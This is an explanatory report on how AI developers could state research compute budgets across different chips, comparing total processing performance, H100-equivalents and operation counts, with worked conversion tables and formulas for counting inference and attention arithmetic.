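# Units for declaring AI research compute budgets across different chips

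## What a declared research compute budget has to measure

A research compute budget states how much computing power an AI developer devotes, or may devote, to research and development over some period. In 2026 several policy groups proposed limits on such budgets because the large AI companies were using AI systems to do more and more of their own research. Any such limit must be stated in some unit. A developer with only one type of chip could declare a number of chips. Large developers use several types, which differ in speed, memory and the number formats they support, so they would have to combine them into a single figure that a regulator or treaty partner could compare with a cap.

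No widely adopted standard exists for declaring research compute budgets across different chips. The nearest precedents are export controls on chips, rules about the computing used to train models, and papers on how governments might verify agreements about AI. Each has a different purpose, so a rule for deciding which chips can be exported may not work for measuring the compute used in a year of research.

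AI hardware varies a great deal. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, lists more than 180 accelerators (chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI) in its catalogue *AI chips*. Nvidia's products supply over 60% of total AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Chips from the same maker can also differ widely. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a listing of chip specifications and benchmarks, shows Nvidia's H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, readable at 3.35 terabytes a second, and the newer B200 with 180 gigabytes, readable at 8 terabytes a second.

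### The proposals that create the need

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not specify what pacing would involve, and several groups have since tried to do so.

The most quantitative proposal is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). It sets out four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for approved uses, a cap on the capability of the models that companies may use for research, and a ceiling on assessed risk. Under the compute option, a company would have to devote at least 70% of its compute (an example figure) to running models for external customers and at least 25% to "transparent" safety research, whose code and results it would publish with limited exceptions. That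 leaves at most 5% for training new models, running experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the allocation. The safety share would start much lower, at around 5%, and rise once the publication rules seemed to be leading to safety work without too much capabilities progress alongside it.

In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a budget that counted only R&D would leave out about half of the company's compute.

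The AI Futures Project expresses both minimums as shares of a company's "compute" but doesn't specify a unit. Unless all the chips are alike, the share depends on the unit. If compute were measured by counting chips, a company could serve its customers on the oldest 70% and keep the newest for research. The group also lists absolute limits and taxes among the forms a rule might take, and those need a unit too. The choice of unit doesn't matter only under a complete ban, because if external customers must get 100% of the compute, as in the group's version of a pause, the research allowance is zero in any unit.

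The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, also responded more cautiously to the letter in August 2026. It calls the term "pacing" vague and proposes a conditional version. Policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policymakers would give it incentives to move compute and talent to spreading existing AI capabilities more widely or to making further automation safer. This definition specifies no quantity of compute and so no unit. Showing that a company had moved its compute would still require one, and IFP recommends work on verification technology, including a fully verifiable data center.

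*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, including the distribution of compute usage, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A company would report how much compute went to pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (coding and research agents, for instance) and external deployment. A shift towards internal inference, especially relative to external deployment, could indicate that AI systems were taking over more of the research. The paper does not state a precision, so an operation on 4-bit numbers would count the same as one on 16-bit numbers unless somebody added a rule. This matters less for an indicator, which is useful if it moves in the right direction, than it would for a cap, which requires knowing whether a company is just above or just below the limit.

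International proposals raise the same difficulty. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project subtitled "Plan A", describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan depends on a joint regulatory regime, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor's post on Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox's write-up of a podcast episode on the scenario adds that nations use a cap-and-trade scheme for compute to hold growth to one doubling a year. A permit in such a scheme has to represent the same amount of compute for a seller with Nvidia chips and a buyer with Huawei chips. The AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario does not give a unit for the permits.

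Many of these schemes settle on compute because AI research will continue to need it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, observes that most AI research today needs both human experts and computing power. Once AI systems become sufficiently capable at research, only the computing power is necessary, and a regulator can no longer monitor research by tracking the experts.

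### Basic quantities

A compute budget depends on a choice about which chips count as accelerators. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) clearly do, but without a minimum threshold the budget would also have to include laptops. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, set its threshold just below the best Nvidia chip of 2021, which included roughly any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100.

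A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. The plural refers to an amount of arithmetic, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is a rate of doing it. The two terms look similar, and people often mix them up.

Scher supplies a convenient example. He cites an analysis by Barnett, who found that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total computation. The first figure describes a set of machines and the second an amount of work, and one needs a duration to get from one to the other. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a rate that follows from the export-control score in the AI 2027 supplement. For eight of them:

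8 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

10²¹ FLOP ÷ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 127,000 seconds, or about 35 hours

That time assumes the chip runs at its peak rate, the highest speed the maker specifies for it at a given precision. Real programs run slower because chips wait for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the arithmetic a chip did as a share of what it could have done at its peak rate in the same time. At an illustrative utilization of 40%, the same work would take about 88 hours. So a developer with eight H100s could truthfully declare quite different amounts of computing for the same week, depending on whether it reported what the chips could have done or what they did.

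Precision is the number of bits that the chip uses to store each number in a calculation, commonly 16, 8 or 4. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and a chip designed for them can process more of them per second, at some risk to accuracy. Speed comparisons that leave out the precision can therefore mislead badly. SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about nine times the 16-bit rate of the H100 above, but a good part of that factor comes from the shorter numbers. (The B200 figure is "dense", which means that it does not assume the chip can skip over zeros. Makers often advertise a higher "sparse" figure that does.)

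Training and inference use the same chips in different ways. In training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the trained model to get output. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its speed then often depends more on how fast the chip reads the weights from memory than on how fast it calculates.

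Research inference is inference that a developer runs internally to carry out AI research rather than to serve customers. It includes running agents that propose experiments, write the code for them and analyse the results. Some compute is hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, known as rollouts, and then trains on the graded attempts. Producing rollouts is inference, but a company would probably book it under post-training. The AI Futures Project also worries that a company might have an outside firm, acting as an ordinary customer, generate data or rollouts and send back the results. It proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data at all. No choice of unit solves these problems, so a declaration also needs a list of categories. Chan and colleagues consider sorting compute into categories the main practical obstacle, since companies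 already track the totals closely for planning and cost control. They suggest software that tags each job as it enters the cluster, and a second classifier for the logs of internal agents.

### Candidate units and the tests they face

Four units are the main candidates. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator allocated to a task, or active on it, for one hour; a declaration has to specify which. An H100-equivalent expresses computing capacity as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, under a stated definition. Total processing performance (TPP), the score used in US export controls, multiplies a chip's peak rate by the bit length of the operation. A count of operations at a stated precision, such as 8-bit FLOP, adds up the arithmetic the chips carried out. Accelerator-hours and operation counts accumulate over time, as a budget does, whereas TPP and H100-equivalents describe hardware at a given moment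 and have to be multiplied by hours to give an amount of work.

Another candidate is the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2026. It compares chips for inference by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP/s.

Whatever the unit, totals have to add up across chips, so the developer needs a rate for converting each type of chip to that unit. Any single rate describes only one aspect of the chip. On the SemiAnalysis figures, a B200 is worth 2.25 H100s by memory size and about 2.4 by memory speed. By advertised arithmetic speed it is worth nine, but that figure mistakenly compares the chips at different precisions. A raw count of accelerator-hours treats the two chips as equal, which is a conversion rate of one and the least accurate of these rates.

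The unit should also track useful research work, because the purpose of a cap is to limit research. Arithmetic capacity alone tracks this rather poorly. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If those estimates are right, a unit of 8-bit capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work a year later, and a cap set in that unit would have loosened by the same factor without being amended. Better software has a similar effect, which no hardware measure can capture. Chan and colleagues list among the limitations of their metric that the same activity takes less compute after a breakthrough in efficiency. The AI Futures Project would handle this separately by measuring the capabilities of each company's models and adjusting the compute shares in response. That separation seems sensible, and it means that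 a unit can be adequate without capturing everything that makes research faster.

Outsiders must be able to check the figure, but their current estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the institute estimates OpenAI's fleet by converting the company's disclosed electrical power into computing capacity, assuming that its purchases resemble Nvidia's sales mix in each year. For the end of 2025 this gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The 5% left for research under the 70% and 25% minimums would be about 87,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the interval's width. OpenAI is also easier to estimate than other frontier developers, because it is the only one to have disclosed its power capacity over time. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, largely because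 Epoch AI cannot tell how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

Estimates of this kind can expose a developer that hides half its fleet, but they cannot confirm a 5% share. Confirming that requires internal records, so a unit is easier to check if it is based on things that leave records, such as chips, hours and electricity use. Companies will resist showing much more. Chan and colleagues rate compute usage data as highly sensitive because it reveals both a company's resources and how productively it does research. They suggest that governments might collect the data confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

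A developer under a cap will look for ways to reduce the declared number without doing less research. If the unit weights each operation by its bit length, switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers halves the declared total for the same number of operations. If it ignores bit length, the developer has a reason to use longer numbers to get more out of each operation. Neither rule is neutral, and at best a unit can keep the gain from switching small. No choice of unit, however, prevents a developer from labelling capabilities research as "safety". The AI Futures Project's remedy is the publication rule, under which a company that did capabilities research on its safety allocation would pay for all of the research and share the results with its competitors.

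Finally, the unit has to keep its meaning as chips change, which can happen within months. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing capacity of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. The average TPU shipped was about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter. A cap on the number of chips would have allowed that increase, and a cap in any other unit would have needed an up-to-date conversion rate for the new model.

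It is hard to satisfy all of these demands at once. A unit that accounts for memory, communication and precision will track research work more closely than a count of chips, but the developer and the auditor can dispute every extra term. The AI Futures Project finds compute rules appealing partly because they are more black-and-white than judgements of risk, which makes it easier to catch a bribed official who overlooks a violation. A formula with a dozen adjustable weights would lose much of that advantage.

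## Total processing performance and H100-equivalents

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's peak rate by the bit length of the operation, while an H100-equivalent divides the peak rate by that of one Nvidia H100. For most chips the two units lead to the same conversion rate, so a developer could declare its budget in either. The rates differ for a few of the newest chips. Nvidia's GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s by 8-bit speed and about 3.8 by TPP, so a cap in H100-equivalents would have to specify which measure to use.

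### The formula in the export rules

TPP comes from entry 3A090 of the US export-control list, which covers advanced computing chips. The full text of the entry is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a notice from the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of sensitive technology. The formula is:

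TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations the chip could in theory perform each second. A multiply-accumulate, written in the rule as D = A × B + C, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Neural network computation consists mostly of this operation. To compute one output of a layer with 1,000 inputs, a chip multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products, which takes 1,000 multiply-accumulates.

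The 2 in the formula follows the convention on chip makers' data sheets, which count the multiplication and the addition separately. A chip that performs 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second is therefore listed at 990 TFLOP/s (trillion floating-point operations per second). Anybody who starts from the data sheet already has 2 × MacTOPS and only needs to multiply by the bit length, but it is easy to double the figure again by mistake.

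The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit input, the operation counts as 8-bit. The bit length of the running total doesn't matter, although chips often keep the total at a higher precision so that rounding errors don't build up.

Many chips could be scored in more than one way, and the technical notes to the entry cover the main cases. The Bureau uses the theoretical maximum rate, which it assumes is the highest rate the manufacturer claims, rather than the chip's speed in practice. If a chip contains several processing units, the Bureau adds their scores, so a manufacturer can't lower the total by splitting the arithmetic among them. If a chip supports several bit lengths with different scores, the highest score counts.

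Sparse rates, which assume that the chip can skip zeros, do not count. On the H100, the sparse rate is double the dense one. Its sparse 16-bit rate is about 1,980 TFLOP/s, the same as its dense 8-bit rate. Someone who copied the sparse 16-bit rate from a data sheet without reading the footnote would double the chip's score.

A chip needs a licence for export to any destination if its TPP is 4,800 or more. It also needs one if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Performance density has no obvious use in a research budget, since it measures performance per unit of chip area rather than a company's total. A budget rule could, however, borrow the exemption for chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, which would keep laptops and most gaming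 hardware out of the declaration.

The formula applies to one integrated circuit at a time. For an item containing several, export license applicants add up the TPP of each circuit, following the technical notes to 3A090, according to the licensing instructions reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that copies US trade rules (checked in August 2026). The instructions also cover applications for countries with a "per-country TPP allocation". Regulators have therefore drafted quotas in TPP, whether or not any are in force, though these quotas apply to chips shipped rather than computing done.

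### Worked scores for the H100 and the GB300

The H100 performs about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives:

990 × 16 = 15,840

It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers:

1,980 × 8 = 15,840

The scores match because halving the bit length doubles the speed. If a chip's rate at b bits is K ÷ b, for some constant K, multiplying the rate by b gives K at every precision. In the Bureau's example, a chip reaches the 4,800 threshold with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

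Nothing guarantees this doubling, though. A maker decides how much circuitry to devote to each number format, and Nvidia gave its B300 generation an unusually fast 4-bit mode. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a B300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. The GB300 is the same processor in a system that combines it with Nvidia's own CPUs. Its approximate peak rates are 2,500 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 5,000 at 8 bits and 15,000 at 4 bits. (These are rounded figures, and an official declaration should take them from Nvidia's current data sheet, because every score below changes in proportion.)

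16 bits: 2,500 × 16 = 40,000, or 2.5 H100-equivalents

8 bits: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000, or 2.5 H100-equivalents

4 bits: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, or 3.8 H100-equivalents

The export rule uses a chip's highest score, so the GB300's TPP is 60,000. A third possible comparison takes each chip at its fastest precision and ignores bit length. On that basis, the GB300's 15,000 trillion operations a second, against the H100's 1,980 trillion, make it equivalent to 7.6 H100s.

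An absolute cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would allow a company 39,600 GB300s using the 8-bit or 16-bit rate, but only 26,400 using the export-control score.

The choice of score can also affect a percentage rule when a company owns more than one kind of chip. If it owns only GB300s, the score makes no difference, because it changes research compute and total compute by the same factor. But if a company has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 GB300s and may devote 5% of its compute to research, its research allowance is about 17,600 H100-equivalents when each GB300 counts as 2.5, and about 23,900 when each counts as 3.8. If the company did all its research on H100s and used the GB300s only to serve customers, the higher GB300 score would let it use about 6,300 more H100s for research.

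This is a reason to be cautious about borrowing the highest-score rule from export controls. In export controls, the rule errs on the side of safety, because the danger is that a powerful chip leaves the country with too low a score. But under a percentage limit, scoring the chips outside the research programme too high loosens the limit.

IFP gives another reason to prefer the 8-bit figure, at least when comparing newer chips with older ones. In December 2025 it found that frontier laboratories used 8-bit arithmetic more than 4-bit even on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. Earlier Hopper chips, such as the H100, have no 4-bit arithmetic, but they can store a model's weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which captures part of the gain. A Blackwell chip's 4-bit rate therefore overstates its practical advantage over Hopper chips. However, IFP expected 4-bit use to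 grow during 2026 and gave some of its results both ways. It estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling to China, the United States would have between 21 and 49 times as much newly produced AI compute as China in 2026, depending only on whether one rates Blackwell chips at 8 bits or at 4.

### Competing definitions of an H100-equivalent

People often use "H100-equivalent" without defining it, and the definitions that exist differ in the numerical precision at which they compare chips.

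*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines an H100-equivalent as 990 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,840. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Enforcing these limits depends on knowing where the chips are, so the agreement would also require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents.

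The hardware threshold is low, but a cluster just below it could still carry out some of the training runs that the coalition wants to see. Sixteen H100s at their 16-bit peak would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, enough for a run to need approval, or 18 days at an illustrative utilization of 40%. The same machines would take two years at peak to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a much more serious obstacle to runs of that size.

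In TPP, the threshold is 16 × 15,840 = 253,440. Sixteen H100s have a combined 16-bit speed of 16 × 990 = 15,840 TFLOP/s, which is the same number as the TPP of one H100. A declaration that gave the number without the unit could be wrong by a factor of 16.

The draft's two versions of the definition give the same result for an H100 but different results for a GB300. Six GB300s amount to 15.2 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed, which is below the threshold, and to 22.7 by their highest TPP score, which is well above it. Five GB300s also fall below the threshold by the first measure and above it by the second. A treaty would need to state which version prevails. The difference affects only a handful of chips, but it would most interest people trying to stay just under the threshold.

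Outsiders would also struggle to find clusters of this size. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that an agreement can set its compute threshold in FLOP, FLOP/s or TPP, and examine the size at which each enforcement method stops working. They report that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The draft agreement's threshold is more than 600 times smaller. At that scale, a regulator would depend on sales records, declarations, inspections and informants, and a precise unit would do little to help find undeclared chips.

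Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit speed instead. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Integer and floating-point operations count equally. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that developers now widely use 8-bit formats for inference and that the major laboratories also use them for training.

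Epoch AI says that using another precision, or TPP, could produce different ratios, but that in most cases the choice does not matter because speed usually rises as bit length falls. The GB300 is a large exception. Epoch AI estimates that B300 and GB300 systems made up about 47% of the world's capacity for running AI agents by mid-2026, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

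The definitions also differ in a smaller way for chips without an 8-bit mode. Epoch AI uses a chip's highest rate at 8 bits or more, according to its *Methodology*, the documentation for the chip-sales data. A chip that matched the H100's 16-bit speed but had no 8-bit mode would count as half an H100 under Epoch AI's definition and as a whole one under Scher and colleagues' definition.

Epoch AI has used its definition to measure the world's stock of AI chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The data was released on January 8, 2026, and covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI later estimated that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. The total has certainly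 risen since, as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

The main source of uncertainty in these totals is the number of chips, not the conversion rate. Epoch AI has to infer how many chips each company sold, so most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Its first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was 2.5 million chips, which it reduced when Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. A developer filling in a declaration knows how many chips it has, so disagreements over precision would be a larger part of the remaining error.

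People also tend to forget that a total in H100-equivalents isn't a count of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, refer to 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" worldwide. This is so close to Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents that they probably mistook equivalents for physical chips. The two can differ a great deal, since a B200 counts as more than two H100s and a Huawei Ascend 910B counts as about a third of an H100.

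### Conversion rates for ten chips

The table gives approximate dense peak rates in TFLOP/s (or trillions of integer operations a second, where a chip's 8-bit mode uses integers). The number in brackets is the H100-equivalent at that precision. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so the 4-bit H100-equivalents weight each operation by its bit length, as TPP does.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Highest TPP |
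|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 990 (1.0) | 1,980 (1.0) | none | 15,840 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 (2.3) | 4,500 (2.3) | 9,000 (2.3) | 36,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,500 (2.5) | 5,000 (2.5) | 15,000 (3.8) | 60,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,300 (2.3) | 4,600 (2.3) | none | 36,800 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 (1.3) | 2,615 (1.3) | none | 20,900 |
| AMD MI355X | 2,500 (2.5) | 5,000 (2.5) | 10,000 (2.5) | 60,000 (at 6 bits) |
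| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 (0.67) | 1,300 (0.66) | none | 10,700 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 320 (0.32) | 640 (0.32) | none | 5,120 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 (0.81) | 1,600 (0.81), assumed | none | 12,800 |

The 8-bit rates for the TPU v7 and Trainium2 agree with Epoch AI's ratios, which are about 2.3 H100s for the TPU v7 and two-thirds of an H100 for Trainium2. The AMD rates, and the 16-bit rates for the TPU v7 and Trainium2, are rounded from the makers' headline specifications. A regulator would want to check these rounded rates against current data sheets before giving them legal force.

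The highest-score rule can also produce an odd result for the MI355X. AMD rates the chip at about 10,000 TFLOP/s for both 4-bit and 6-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length gives a score of about 40,000 at 4 bits, in line with the scores at 8 and 16 bits, but about 60,000 at 6 bits. A format that few developers use would therefore raise the chip's official score by half.

The rates also depend on system design. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia rates its chips about 10% higher in the combined GB200 and GB300 systems than as standalone B200s and B300s. An official table would have to list the combined and standalone versions separately. Otherwise, a company with 100,000 GB200s could declare them as B200s and reduce its total by about 25,000 H100-equivalents.

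It would also have to say what counts as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI points out that he counted the two dies in each package separately, so the usual count would be three million. A developer that multiplied the number of dies by the conversion rate for a package would declare twice the compute it had.

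Chinese chips are harder to compare because their specifications are often unofficial. For the Ascend 910B, Epoch AI found 16-bit figures ranging from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s, depending on the variant. A company with 100,000 of them could therefore have from about 28,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. Most sources rate the 910C at 800 TFLOP/s, although SemiAnalysis puts it at 780, and IFP's statement that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than the 910C implies roughly 750. Huawei has published no 8-bit rate for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is double the 16-bit rate.

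Three published performance figures for the Siyuan 590, made by Huawei's smaller rival Cambricon, disagree. Epoch AI uses one report's figure of 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.26 H100-equivalents. An analyst's TPP score of 4,493 comes to 0.28. A slide reportedly from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder shows 345 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, or 0.35, which is a third more than the lowest figure. An agreement that included Chinese developers would therefore need either inspectors to test sample chips or a table of values that both sides accept, even if some entries are slightly wrong.

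### What rated speed measures well, and what it leaves out

The main advantage of a unit based on rated speed is that outsiders can check the calculation. Most chipmakers publish specifications to sell their chips, and a company that buys from Nvidia or AMD has no control over those figures. An auditor who knows how many chips of each type the company has can look up their rated speeds and calculate the total in a spreadsheet. The auditor can then compare the result with Epoch AI's estimates, in H100-equivalents, of how much compute the leading developers use for research, training and inference.

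This independence is weaker for Google, which designs its TPUs and also develops AI models on them. Under the export rule, a chip's score is based on the highest rate its manufacturer claims. If research budgets used the same approach, Google's declaration would depend on specifications it wrote itself. An obviously low figure would embarrass Google, and cloud customers would notice it, but a regulator might reasonably ask for a test of the chip.

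A simple sum of speeds is less suited to predicting how much work the chips can do. Epoch AI considers operations per second the most useful single metric, but calls its own measure an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. For example, the H100 and H200 share a row in the table and contain the same logic die, but the H200's memory is faster and larger (141 gigabytes rather than 80), which makes it better at inference. A developer that replaced every H100 in its research cluster with an H200 could run noticeably more research agents and still declare the same total.

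The difference is larger for newer chips. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, described in the iXBT article, estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents. In the test case, a model already holds 262,000 tokens of context and processes about 1,000 new ones for each request. One GB300 equals eight H200s on this measure, but only 2.5 when compared by 8-bit speed. Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's estimated capacity for this kind of work in mid-2026, but only 50% of its peak computing capacity.

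So a research budget in H100-equivalents would probably undercount research inference on the newest machines by a factor of about three. But it isn't clear that the index would be a better legal unit. When Epoch AI tested its model on Kimi K3, a large open-weight language model, a GB300 achieved about half the throughput the index predicted. The result also depends on the test case. IFP examined Nvidia's claim that its Blackwell systems are 30 times better than the H200 at inference and concluded that Nvidia had compared Blackwell at its best with Hopper at its worst. After adjusting for price, IFP estimated that the two were nearly equal on many inference workloads and that Blackwell was up to five times better on the workloads that suited it most. Each of these multipliers may be right for some workload, so companies would keep disputing them if a legal limit depended on one.

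H100-equivalents also don't account for software. IFP describes the software for Huawei's chips as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters, which makes the practical gap between Huawei and Nvidia wider than the gap in their specifications. A Chinese developer using Huawei chips would then get less research out of each declared H100-equivalent than an American developer using Nvidia chips. The Chinese developer could fairly object to a common cap for that reason, and might stop objecting once the software improved.

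Neither unit measures how long a chip runs, so a chip still in its crate counts as much as one that runs day and night. Even an honest declaration can therefore overstate the compute in use, because new chips take months to install. Assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and operation, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. A declaration of rated speed would count all 20 million.

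## Counting the operations of research inference

A developer that declares operations counts only the arithmetic its chips performed, so idle chips add nothing to the total. It can estimate this arithmetic from the size of the model and the amount of text the model processed:

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for a given token. Each one takes one multiply-accumulate per token, which counts as two operations. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, whether it is reading the token or generating it. Cankaya (2026) uses this formula in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* to estimate how much compute an inspector would need to re-run samples of a developer's inference.

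The equivalent formula for training has a 6 in place of the 2 because training adds a backward pass. This pass computes how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

Developers differ slightly over which parameters to count. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts the output layer but not the input embedding, a table in which the model looks up each token without any multiplication. The difference is small for a large model, but a rule should still specify which parameters to include.

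### An example with 30,000 agents

Suppose that a developer runs 30,000 research agents, about the number Anthropic reported in September 2026. Assume also that each agent generates 50 tokens a second on a model with 100 billion active parameters. (Neither of these two figures comes from Anthropic.)

30,000 × 50 = 1.5 million tokens a second

1.5 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

About 300 H100s could do this work at their 16-bit peak of 990 TFLOP/s each. Text generation runs far below the peak rate, and the developer would need about 3,000 H100s at 10% utilization or 30,000, one per agent, at 1%. The operation count is 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in all three cases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software.

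Over a year, the agents would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just below 10²⁵ FLOP, the training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model has "high-impact capabilities".

The example counts only the text that the agents write, but agents also read code, logs and papers. Cankaya cites a study by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, in which the average request had about 5,400 tokens of input and 600 of output. If the research agents had the same ratio and processed all their input from scratch, they would perform 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ten times the figure above. Most OpenRouter customers aren't running AI research, so the agents' ratio could be quite different. Still, a declaration based only on generated tokens could omit most of the operations.

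### Attention and long contexts

The formula also leaves out part of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier tokens in its context (the text it can currently draw on). For each new token, the chip multiplies numbers derived from that token by numbers derived from every earlier one. These multiplications do not use the model's weights, so a formula based on the number of weights does not include them. The number of multiplications grows with the length of the context.

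*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives a training formula with a term for attention. Dividing it by three leaves the forward pass, which is all that inference needs:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters + 4 × layers × width × context length

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token between layers. A conventional model with 80 layers and a width of 10,240 has about 100 billion parameters, which gives the following results:

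| Context length (tokens) | Attention FLOP per token | Addition to the simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 2% |
| 10,000 | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 16% |
| 61,000 | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 100% |
| 262,000 | 8.6 × 10¹¹ | 430% |

Leaving attention out of the count usually changes training estimates little. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the simple formula against a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the detailed figure of 4.06 × 10²⁵. They recommend a more detailed formula if training moves mainly to sequences of more than 100,000 tokens.

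Research agents may already work with contexts of that length. Epoch AI's test case for its inference index has 262,000 tokens of context, at which the simple formula would count less than a fifth of the arithmetic in the model above. Cankaya estimates that attention requires as much computation as the feed-forward layers (the largest block of weights in most models) when the context is about three times the model's width, or roughly 31,000 tokens here. He adds that his estimate ignores the trend towards sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and linear attention, which compares it with a compressed summary of them. Two models with the same number of active parameters can therefore differ several-fold in FLOP per token at long contexts. A rule would work better if it required a separate formula for each model, including attention, instead of fixing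 one formula for all models.

### Choices a counting rule must make

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A model with a trillion parameters might use 100 billion of them for any one token. Erben and colleagues would count only these active parameters. A tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses the total when it lacks the active count, which would overstate this model's compute tenfold. For models that use more experts for some tokens than for others, averaging the active count over the period seems reasonable. Auditors would need to check the active count, because reporting half the true number would halve most of the declared total.

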